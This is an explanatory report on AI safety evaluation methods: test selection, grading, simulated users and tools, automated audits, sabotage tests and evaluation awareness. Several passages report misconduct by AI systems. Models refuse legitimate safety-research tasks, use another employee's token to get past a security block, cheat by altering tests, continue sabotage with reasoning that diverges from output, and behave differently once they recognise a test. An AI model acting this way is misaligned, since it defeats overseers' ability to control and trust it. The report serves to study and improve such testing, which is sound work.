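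The tests and the audit counted different things as failures. On one set of 30 test questions about suicide, Ash gave a direct answer 11.3% of the time. But the set includes harmless questions, such as which state has the highest suicide rate, and Ash gave almost no direct answers to the questions that clinicians had rated high or very high risk. In the audit of real use, a failure meant that someone at risk received no crisis resources, such as a helpline number. A harmful reply that included a helpline number would therefore not count as a failure. The audit found three failures in the 800 conversations that a language model had flagged for possible risk, or 0.38%.

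The tests also used the chatbot alone, while real users were protected by a separate program that watches for signs of risk and displays crisis resources. That program caught 456 of the 800 flagged conversations. Clinicians reviewed the others and found real risk in 80. The chatbot had offered crisis resources on its own in 77 of these and failed to in three, or about 4%. This rate is more comparable to the test results than 0.38% is, and it falls within the range of Ash's scores on the written tests. The study therefore gives little reason to think that the written prompts exaggerated the chatbot's own failures.

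The real conversations contained material that a prompt writer would be unlikely to invent. One user devised a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of danger. The separate program missed later messages that used only the code, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and offered help.

Written tests can also give conflicting results, so relying on one set can be misleading. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 responded safely in all 2,000 trials on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders from SimpleSafetyTests, an older set published in 2023. On ten prompts about suicide and self-harm from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, GPT-5.1 gave harmful responses 44% of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 29% of the time.

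### Prompts kept because a model failed on them

Evaluators often replace prompts that no longer cause failures with ones that current models fail on. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail in 500 of 10,000 situations, and 250 of those situations are the same for both. A test made from the old model's failures would give the old model a failure rate of 100% and the new one 50%, although the two are equally safe. It would also omit the 250 situations where only the new model fails.

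Real models' failures overlap only partly. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave 6,000 prompts, about half of them malicious, to seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. At least one model responded harmfully to 509 of the prompts. Of these, 159 drew a harmful response from only one model each, and 18 drew one from all seven. Another 43 drew harmful responses from all three Gemma models and no others, so a test built from Gemma's failures would include many prompts that make the other families look safe.

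Selecting only the prompts that worked also inflates the failure rate. Across all 6,000 prompts, 3.7% of responses were harmful. If an evaluator kept only the 509 prompts that had drawn a harmful response from at least one model, the rate would be 43%.

The way OpenAI chose its test cases could also explain why its test of mental-health emergencies overstated the improvement in real traffic. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company built its new tests for mental-health emergencies and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models had not handled well. The table compares the August and October versions of GPT-5, with the reductions on the tests calculated from OpenAI's rounded scores.

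| Subject | Failures on the test, August | Failures on the test, October | Reduction on the test | Estimated reduction in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | 80% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |

The test of emotional reliance also overstated the improvement, as we would expect if OpenAI chose prompts because the old model had failed on them. For suicide and self-harm, the reduction on the test nearly matches the one in real traffic, but other safeguards that OpenAI introduced during the same period may explain part of the latter. Two older self-harm tests in the addendum show smaller reductions, of 47% and 44%. The choice of prompts is probably not the only cause of these differences, since developers also work hardest on the failures they know about.

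Difficult prompts are still useful for finding weaknesses, and OpenAI has also used a set of them as a baseline for judging forecasts from replayed conversations. But a difficult prompt does not necessarily help distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. In Kaur's example, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of safe models, the same failure would lower the odds only to two-thirds of what they were. Kaur recommends testing each attack method on a model known to be unsafe, which few developers report doing.

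### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

The measured failure rate depends on how harm is defined, even when the prompts and responses are the same. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five had developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Many of the others took a definition from earlier work or relied on an automatic grader to judge harm.

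The team then attacked two older models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, with all 520 AdvBench requests and applied eight graders from these papers to the same responses. One attack added a computer-generated string of text to each request. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 responses to this attack and judged it successful on 4.2% of requests for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The eight graders' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

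The graders all agreed on 928 of the responses. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 that the researcher had judged harmful, so the graders disagreed on most of the cases that determine the failure rate. In one example, a model asked for fake news wrote an obvious joke about a pizza-powered car. A grader that checks only for refusals counts this as a successful attack, while one that checks whether the text could plausibly cause harm may not.

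The choice of grader could reverse the ranking of the models. The HarmBench grader rated Llama 2 more vulnerable, by 4.4% to 1.9%, largely because it missed fake news and fake reviews from Llama 3. OpenAI's moderation tool rated Llama 3 more vulnerable, by 7.7% to 3.5%, largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The HarmBench difference could be due to chance, and the researcher's labels showed little difference between the models. Larger differences depended less on the grader. Every grader rated a second attack, which disabled the models' internal mechanism for refusing, as far more successful than the first.

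Some of the variation comes from choices made after grading. One grader scored harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. The rate also depends on whether it is calculated per prompt or per response. Kaur cites a published test of Claude 2 in which four of 328 prompts produced a harmful response. The developers sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. The rate per response could be from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts produced one harmful response, to 1.2%, if each produced five.

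Experts disagree about what makes a good response in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. A change of a few percentage points in a failure rate may therefore reflect who rated the responses.

Harmful text is also only a proxy for actual harm. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object that red-teaming exercises stop as soon as a model produces something dangerous, without testing what anyone could do with it. They propose measuring how well people perform a harmful task with the model's help, then dividing that by how well they perform it with ordinary tools such as web search. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model gave people no advantage over those tools, even if its answer looked alarming.

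Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so such experiments need safe tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, and researchers must then show that results on the safe tasks carry over to the dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking that results on a safe task predict results on other similar tasks. Their example of a minimum standard is that the safe task should account for more than a quarter of the variation in those results.

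## Simulated users compared with human users

In a long conversation, each user message depends on the model's previous reply, so evaluators can't write the user's side in advance. Hiring people to hold thousands of conversations is slow and expensive, so evaluators often have a second language model play the user. They then need to know whether the tested model would do equally well with a person.

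### How a model plays a customer

Evaluators give the user model instructions that the tested model does not receive. These normally contain a goal and the facts the user knows, and some also include a *persona*, a description of the user's character and way of writing. The two models take turns, and the user model receives the conversation so far before each of its turns. The conversation ends when the user model writes a stop marker or the conversation reaches a length limit.

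*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test customer-service agents, which are models that can act through software tools. The test has 115 tasks in a simulated shop and 50 at a simulated airline. In one shop task, the user model plays Yusuf Rossi, who wants to exchange two items from an order for a keyboard with clicky switches and a thermostat that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with coloured lighting, he will take one with no lighting. According to the instructions, he is also detail-oriented and wants to deal with everything in one go.

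In a recorded run with GPT-4o as the agent, the user model began by asking for a couple of exchanges. The agent requested an email address, which the instructions didn't contain, so the user model said it was not comfortable sharing one and gave a name and postcode instead. It then described only the keyboard. The agent offered two alternatives, the user model chose the unlit one, and the agent processed the exchange. The user model then brought up the thermostat, which could no longer be exchanged because the shop allows only one exchange per order.

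A program grades each run by comparing the final database with the only correct outcome. In some tasks it also checks that the agent gave the user certain facts. This run failed because the agent had exchanged only one item. Yao and colleagues blame the agent, which had the shop's rules and should have asked about both items first. But the agent would probably have succeeded if the user model had described both items at once. The measured failure rate therefore depends partly on when the user model provides information.

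This kind of grading also requires unusually clear requests, whereas real customers may not know exactly what they want. The team ran each task repeatedly and rewrote the instructions until only one outcome could satisfy them.

### Shoppers in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave 18 of the shop tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They recruited eight groups of about 40 people and one group of 22, and each person did four tasks. The agent was always GPT-4o.

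On all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. An agent could therefore appear to improve by almost 9 percentage points only because its evaluators switched to a newer simulator.

To choose the 18 tasks, the team ran each candidate task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user. It took three tasks from each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%, so the average with simulated users was 50%. The average with American participants was 45.2%, close to the simulated figure because large errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks where it had never succeeded with simulated users, and 39.0% of the time on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

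The team measured these errors with a version of *expected calibration error*:

ECE = Σ wᵢ × |human success rate − simulated success rate|,

where i is a difficulty level and wᵢ is the share of human attempts at that level. For the American participants it was 15.1 percentage points.

Part of the error on the hardest tasks may come from how the team chose them. A task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one in three chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks in the 0% group were probably easier than they looked. The same effect can't explain the fall from 60% to 39%, because the average for all shop tasks was about 68%, and tasks chosen for scoring 60% would be expected to move up towards that average when retested. However, each level had only three tasks.

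The simulator also matched some groups of people better than others.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference between the two American groups remained after the team allowed for age, education and experience with AI. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% versus 33.4%, though the second figure comes from the group of 22. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

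Changing the simulator's instructions made simulated users match people more closely for some groups and less closely for others. Simulated users had included polite words such as "please" in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to be less polite, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated user an Indian name and home city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but using a Kenyan name and home city increased it for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

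Simulated and human conversations also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones. They blamed the user alone for 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the human ones. A developer who studied only the simulated failures might work on the agent's accuracy and overlook its difficulty with people who misunderstand or leave things out. Assigning blame is partly a matter of judgement, though, and Yao and colleagues had attributed at most 4% of failures in their airline tasks to the simulated user.

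### How closely 31 simulators resembled people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran all 165 τ-bench tasks with 451 people in the United States, and then with 31 user models. Three people attempted each task, and GPT-5.2 was the agent. The team combined its comparisons into a *User-Sim Index*, the average of six scores from 0 to 100:

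- Communication style, including politeness and message length.
- Information, meaning how much users reveal and how early.
- Clarification, including questions and expressions of doubt.
- Reaction to errors, including frustration, accusations and changes of plan.
- Task outcomes, calculated as 100 × (1 − ECE), with ECE as a fraction.
- Ratings, meaning how closely the simulated users' opinions of the agent match people's.

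Each of the first four scores averages several features, and the score for a feature is

100 × 2 × (smaller value) / (simulated value + human value).

For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs. The politeness score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / 64.3, or about 48. Identical percentages would score 100.

Groups of people scored 92.7 when the team compared them with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users. For example, Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2026) suggests this is because developers train assistants to write complete, well-organised answers, while people put in partial effort and refine their requests as they go.

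The simulated users were too cooperative. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. When an agent opened the wrong flight booking, one participant bluntly repeated that it was the wrong reservation. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised and told the agent to add three bags to that booking anyway.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. Its failure rate with that simulator was 22.2%, about two-fifths lower than the 36.4% with people. With four models trained specially to imitate people or users, the agent succeeded less often than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty in following the task instructions, not to greater realism.

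A simulated user with a high index can still forecast failures inaccurately. GPT-5.1 resembled people more closely overall than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an index of 73.5 compared with 60.3, but its calibration error was more than twice as large, at 0.172 compared with 0.081. Claude's error was the same as that between groups of people. Some features in the index, such as the use of long dashes, probably have little effect on an agent's success. Evaluators who want to predict failures should therefore check the outcome score separately, as the team recommends.

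Even the success rate with human users depends on the grader. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the database check marked as failures. Some may have missed a mistake in their booking, and others may have accepted a reasonable solution that the task's designers had not allowed for.

The team also tried to fix the simulator by telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, and express doubt and frustration. On 50 tasks, this cut the share of polite messages from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for human users. But expressions of doubt rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for human users, and the calibration error grew from 0.18 to 0.29.

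Each of the two customer-service studies compared simulated and human users on only one agent, so neither tested whether simulated users rank agents correctly. The human participants were also paid to act out someone else's problem, so they only approximate real customers, though they do so better than a language model does.

### People asking for medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap in a study of 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about patients who fall ill in everyday life. Participants had to name the conditions that might be relevant and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web search.

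The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used the models were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and were worse at naming conditions. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms, and only seven of those 16 users supplied more later. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, so many people saw a correct suggestion and left it out of their answer. A simulated patient would have to omit symptoms and fail to use correct suggestions the way these people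 did.

GPT-4o was instructed to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and not invent symptoms. But it had named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when given the scenarios directly. Some of that knowledge probably influenced what it reported and which suggestions it accepted.

Simulated patients' scores also did not predict well which scenarios people would find difficult. For each of the three models, Bean and colleagues fitted a line that predicted people's scores from the simulated ones. A slope of 1 would mean that people scored 10 points higher on a scenario where simulated patients scored 10 points higher, and a slope of 0 would mean no relationship. The slopes ranged from −0.17 to −0.01 for naming conditions and from 0.20 to 0.33 for choosing an action. The estimates are imprecise because there were ten scenarios, but even the top of the widest uncertainty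 range, for naming conditions with Command R+, is only 0.50.

Repeating the simulated conversations added little information. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right action in all ten attempts or in none. People given the same scenario varied much more.

The models date from 2024, and current ones have more medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether people would get better results from them. The scenarios also covered common conditions, and the participants were not ill or frightened, so the study does not show how people would fare with a rare disease or in a real emergency.

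### Why rare failures may be harder to simulate

Simulated users may be even less accurate for rare failures than for these common ones. A simulator can match typical users well and still leave out the few whose behaviour leads to rare failures, such as people who are confused or distressed, who keep pressing after a refusal, or who write in an unusual way.

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice to half of the users who keep pressing after a refusal and to one in 10,000 other users. If 1% of real users keep pressing, the chatbot fails in about 0.51% of conversations. Testing with simulated users who always accept a refusal would give a rate of 0.01%, about 50 times too low, even though they behave like 99% of real users. This error could occur even if the simulated users' messages matched those of real users in average length and politeness.

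This is an inference, since the customer-service and medical studies measured only common failures. The larger errors for speakers of African American Vernacular English are consistent with it, but neither that dialect nor those failures are rare.

Evaluators can instruct simulated users to be distressed or persistent, which lets tests cover these behaviors but doesn't ensure that they are realistic. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that models often exaggerate such instructions, each in its own way. Told to be extremely distraught, Llama 3 added stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o said it was really upset. GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with τ-bench's original instructions, which include scripted moods, and 514 after the team removed the moods. Removing them also raised the average success rate on shop tasks from 61.4%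 to 68.4%, so the scripting caused some of the original failures. A simulated user who announces despair in every message could also make a test of self-harm conversations too easy, because some people in danger hide their despair.

### Building simulated users from real conversations

Zhu and colleagues propose copying the habits of real users instead of inventing personas. They had GPT-4o write profiles of 7,275 WildChat users from their conversations. Each profile contains up to 15 instructions about how the person writes, such as repeating words for emphasis, with examples from their messages. It also includes any personal details, such as age or education, that GPT-4o could find or infer.

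To test the profiles, the team simulated 600 of the real conversations twice, once with only the user's goal and once with both the goal and the profile. GPT-4o then judged whether the simulated and real users matched on five aspects of their behaviour.

| Aspect | Matches without profile | Matches with profile |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and emotion | 7.2% | 39.0% |
| Writing style | 6.2% | 26.2% |
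| Technical knowledge | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| Sharing of information | 7.7% | 36.0% |
| Pacing | 6.5% | 32.0% |
| Average | 24.2% | 45.3% |

The profiles therefore closed about 28% of the gap between the original average and a perfect match. Technical knowledge was already close to its maximum, which raises both averages. With it excluded, matches rose from about 7% to 33%.

Expecting simulated users to match real users perfectly may be unfair, because a real person would not behave identically if they had the same conversation twice. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing whole sets of simulated and real conversations rather than individual pairs, checking whether emotions or errors are equally common in both sets.

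The results may overstate how well a profile would predict the same person's behaviour in a new conversation, because for 530 of the 600 conversations, the profile drew partly on the conversation that the simulator was trying to reproduce. The team removed examples taken from that conversation but kept the general instructions.

On τ-bench, adding randomly chosen profiles to the simulated users lowered GPT-4.1's average success rate from 48.3% to 45.1% on airline tasks and from 68.4% to 64.9% on retail tasks. This drop is consistent with the finding that ordinary simulators are too cooperative. But the effect ranged from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 7.3, depending on which model simulated the user. The team also did not test the same agent with people, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new success rates are closer to those with human users.

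Some of the added failures look realistic. One simulated user wrote so briefly that the agent cancelled four reservations instead of two. Another demanded a refund in capital letters, and the agent took it as a request to cancel. In a third case, however, the simulator caused the failure. The task required the user to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling, but a hesitant persona agreed to cancel at the first offer, which removed the persistence that an evaluator might want to test.

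Newer methods are designed to keep the user model both on task and lifelike. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that a third of real users' messages only repeated information they had already given. Its simulator, UserLM-2.0, repeated itself less than some others and conveyed 90% of the user's requirements by the end of a conversation, compared with 68% for the earlier UserLM-8B.

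Profiles built from real conversations can include only the kinds of people and situations in the collection. Zhu and colleagues used the version of WildChat without toxic conversations, then kept only English ones with at least three substantial exchanges. Two-thirds of the users had contributed a single conversation, which seldom shows how someone behaves both on an ordinary day and in a crisis. To simulate rare users this way, evaluators would first need to find enough of them in real logs, then check the simulated versions against conversations not used to build the profiles.

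## Simulated tools and workplaces, and models that recognise a test

An AI agent acts through software, so evaluators must supply that software as well as a user. To test whether an office assistant leaks a secret, they need to give it an inbox to search and a way to send messages. For τ-bench, the customer-service test, programmers built a working database and tools, and a language model played only the customer. Building software this way is too slow for evaluators who want hundreds of different workplaces, so they often have a language model invent the results of the agent's actions too.

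### A language model in place of software

An agent uses a tool by writing a *tool call*, which names the tool and gives details such as a file name. Normally a program runs the call and returns a result. In a simulated workplace, a second model reads the call and the history so far, then writes what a program might have returned. The files and messages exist only in the transcript, so the agent can't damage anything, and evaluators can add a payroll system or a hospital pharmacy by describing it.

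Suppose an evaluator wants to see how carefully an agent pays a supplier's invoice. A run might go like this:

1. The agent lists the files in the invoice folder. The simulator makes up four names, including "Harlow_March.pdf".
2. The agent opens that file. The simulator writes an invoice from Harlow for £4,820, with a bank account number.
3. The agent looks up Harlow in the supplier list. If the simulator carelessly writes a different account number, it creates a sign of fraud that the evaluator did not plan.
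4. The agent pays the invoice. The simulator reports a new balance, which should be £4,820 lower than the old one.
5. The agent checks the payment history. If the simulator leaves out the payment, the agent may pay again.

Real accounting software would avoid these errors because it keeps one record of each account and payment. The simulator has only the transcript, and a longer run gives it more details to keep consistent. An inconsistency can make the agent fail in a way it wouldn't with working software, as with the second payment, and can also reveal that the software is fake.

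Ruan and colleagues published ToolEmu, an early system of this kind, in 2023. It used GPT-4 to simulate 36 sets of tools in 144 test cases. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures it found would be valid failures in the real world. That figure doesn't measure how many real failures the simulation would miss, or how often any failure would occur in use.

### Petri and the search for realism

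Anthropic turned to automated auditing because there were more behaviours to check than researchers could test by hand. Petri, an open-source tool it released in October 2025, has a model create the whole scenario. A researcher writes a short *seed instruction* that describes a situation and the behaviour of interest. An *auditor* model then writes the tested model's standing instructions, defines its tools, plays the user and invents the tool results. A *judge* model scores the transcript for problems such as deception.

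*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) reproduces one of these seeds. The tested model works through small coding tasks until it receives a message that a newer model is about to replace it. It can edit the program that will shut it down, and the audit tests whether it does.

Such audits can show that a failure is possible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes an audit in which the model needed a command that the company had blocked for security reasons. The model found another employee's access token, wrote in its reasoning that using it was "ethically questionable", and used it anyway.

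Estimating a rate from these audits is harder, partly because the auditor can return to an earlier point and try a different approach, and often does when the model refuses or mentions a test. Suppose a model calls the first version of a scene a test but not the second. An evaluator who counts only the final version records no mention, one who counts a mention in any version records one, and one who averages the versions records half a mention. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports all three figures for this reason.

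The case study also found that the original Petri was often unrealistic. Without enough guidance, the auditor invented suspiciously convenient tools and results that looked obviously fake. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a filter that checks each of the auditor's actions and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. The team also revised the seeds, adding specific names and places and making the opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious. Together, the two changes reduced Claude models' mentions of being in a test by a median of 47.3%.

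Most models misbehaved about as often as before, but several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that some models had missed the opportunity to act, which now came later and among mundane material. A more realistic test can therefore produce fewer failures even if the model is no safer. To estimate the conditional failure rate, evaluators need to count only the runs in which the model noticed the opportunity.

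Kissane and colleagues measure realism by giving a judge model one audit transcript and one real transcript and asking which is real. The *realism win rate* is how often the judge picks the audit, and 50% would mean it can't tell them apart. In 50 audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to fix code without changing its tests, one of which no correct code could pass. When the auditor could copy real standing instructions, tool definitions and code, the win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge objected less often that a transcript was too clean, but it cited contradictory tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had more details to track.

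This large gain in realism did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated by altering the tests. The older Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more in the realistic versions, but the estimate was imprecise.

Real material also helped much less when the situation was implausible. In the shutdown scenario, adding real material left the win rate near zero, rewriting the seed raised it to 15.0%, and doing both raised it to 19.3%. Giving the auditor examples of real users' messages did not substantially improve its imitations of them either.

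Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Petri's third version has an add-on called Dish, which runs the tested model with the instructions and surrounding software it would have in real use.

### Testing for sabotage of safety research

UK AISI used Petri to test whether a model would secretly sabotage work meant to make future models safer. AI companies increasingly use their models as research assistants, and waiting for such sabotage to happen in real use would be dangerous. In the case study, the tested model played a research assistant inside an AI company, with tasks that included generating training data and choosing a system to monitor other models.

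The researchers varied four features of each scenario:

- The purpose of the research, such as reducing a model's tendency to preserve itself or improving its mathematics.
- The method, such as generating data or summarising experiments.
- Whether the research would change the tested model itself or a different one.
- Whether the tested model worked alone or with a user.

The tests covered GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. A grader flagged a few runs as sabotage, but people reviewed a sample of these and found only false alarms. In most of them, the model had done the task imperfectly for a reasonable purpose.

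Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, for example with research that would reduce a model's autonomy. UK AISI's staff met similar refusals in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 declined to format descriptions of the test scenarios, on the grounds that the research involved deception. These anecdotes can't establish a rate, but they confirm that the refusals also happened outside the simulation.

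The auditor sometimes changed the test. It was instructed to find misbehaviour, and in one supposedly harmless scenario it turned a task about improving mathematics into one about training models to do pupils' homework instead of teaching the pupils. Models sometimes refused the altered task. An evaluator who relied on the original description would have concluded that the models objected to mathematics research.

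To check the simulation, the researchers collected real sessions of staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They summarised each task and had the auditor simulate a new session from the summary. They then showed models a real session and a simulated one and asked which was the test. Most did worse than chance, and the best, the early Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, so the simulated software was fairly convincing to those models on ordinary tasks. All the models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from real sessions, often because the scenarios involved higher stakes.

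### Starting a sabotage attempt and continuing one

A follow-up study, UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, used 297 scenarios and again found no model that started sabotage on its own. It added a test in which another model wrote the start of a sabotage attempt. This was presented to the tested model as its own earlier work, and the model could either correct the problem or continue the sabotage. UK AISI later repeated the test with newer models, and Anthropic published the results in June 2026.

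| Model | Continued the sabotage, first round | Continued the sabotage, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not tested | 1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% | 2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not tested | 14% |

Mythos 5 continued sabotage far more often than the other models in the same round. In 69% of the cases where it did so and the supplied history included reasoning about sabotage, its reasoning did not match its visible output.

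The rates are less stable than Mythos 5's ranking might suggest. Mythos Preview's rate fell from 7% to 2% between the rounds, which used different versions of the model and different methods for making the scenes realistic. These figures also don't estimate how often a model will sabotage research in real use, because nobody knows how often it would find itself partway through a sabotage attempt, as could happen if it took over another agent's work.

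The absence of unprompted sabotage is also limited evidence. If the 297 scenarios were independent trials, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the sabotage rate at about 1% for that mix of tasks. At that rate, a company that gave its agents 100,000 such tasks could have about 1,000 cases of sabotage. The true limit is probably higher, because the scenarios are variations on a few shared themes.

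It could be higher still, because UK AISI had no confirmed cases of sabotage to tune its grader on and so doesn't know what share of real sabotage the grader detects. And a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught. The results are evidence against a strong tendency to sabotage research in scenes like these, but they can't rule out a rare tendency, or one that appears only when a model believes the situation is real.

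### Identifying a test, mentioning it and acting on it

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers use the term for several findings that don't always occur together. A model may identify a test when asked, it may raise the possibility unprompted, and it may behave differently as a result.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), their work introduced the term "evaluation awareness" for the ability to identify tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that the models' judgements correlated strongly with people's. Signs of a test included technical terms from testing, tools for submitting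 an answer and unusually formal conversation.

As a model trains, it can become more likely to mention tests without being prompted. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes a model whose rate of such mentions rose from 2% early in a training run to 20.6% late in the run. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned tests so often that the results seemed unreliable.

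In a simulated pharmacy, Mythos 5 found a prescription for ten times the normal dose of the blood thinner warfarin, due to be dispensed automatically with no pharmacist on duty. Without being prompted, it called the situation "a classic agentic safety test" and considered what the "correct" behaviour for the test would be. It decided to alert someone but not to stop the prescription itself. The transcript can't show whether it would have made the same choice if it had believed the patient was real.

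A model that never mentions tests may still be good at identifying them. In UK AISI's June results, Mythos 5 never mentioned a test in the unprompted sabotage scenarios. Yet when asked to tell real sessions from simulated copies, it was right 84% of the time, compared with 60% for Opus 4.7. UK AISI's new realism methods greatly reduced how often models mentioned tests but barely affected their ability to identify tests.

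Asking a model whether it is being tested may prompt it to look for clues, so a correct answer does not prove that it had already noticed the test. Anthropic therefore also measured Mythos 5's internal activity. One method compared the activity with patterns recorded while the model read texts about testing or monitoring. Another translated the activity into words and checked whether they referred to an evaluation. Both gave higher readings in audits than in real coding sessions, but they correlated only weakly with each other and with the model's own answers. Anthropic concludes that the measures may capture different kinds of awareness, or that some may be inaccurate.

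Models also mistake real situations for tests. Kissane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests. When Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered harmful messages from real WildChat users, about 1% of their responses mentioned that this might be a test.

### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

A model could recognise every test and still behave as it would in real use, and some evidence is consistent with this. Making the coding audits more realistic did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated, and Petri 2.0's changes left most misbehaviour rates about the same. In UK AISI's case study, models often said they might be in a test, then carried on as if the task were real.

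But these comparisons are indirect, because a more realistic scene differs in other ways too. Researchers have therefore tried to change a model's awareness of being tested while keeping the scene the same. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, altered what OpenAI models had written in their reasoning about being in a test. The models took fewer covert actions when the reasoning showed awareness of a test and more when it did not.

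Anthropic intervened on Mythos 5's internal activity instead. Like Angell and colleagues, the researchers took the difference in activity between contrasting sets of texts. They then subtracted a small amount of that difference while Mythos 5 worked through 200 audit scenarios. They did this separately for three patterns:

- One came from texts about an AI in a test, contrasted with texts about an AI in an ordinary conversation.
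- Another came from texts saying that someone was monitoring the output, contrasted with texts saying that no one was.
- The last came from texts about an agent that behaves differently when someone is watching.

Subtracting the last pattern had the clearest effect. Mythos 5 mentioned tests significantly less often and misbehaved more. It more readily accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify, and it bypassed steps that required approval. In many of the runs that changed most, its reasoning still identified the problem, but it went ahead. Attempts to preserve itself or gain power stayed rare. Subtracting the monitoring pattern also raised misbehaviour but did not significantly reduce mentions of tests, and subtracting the testing pattern had no clear effect on either.

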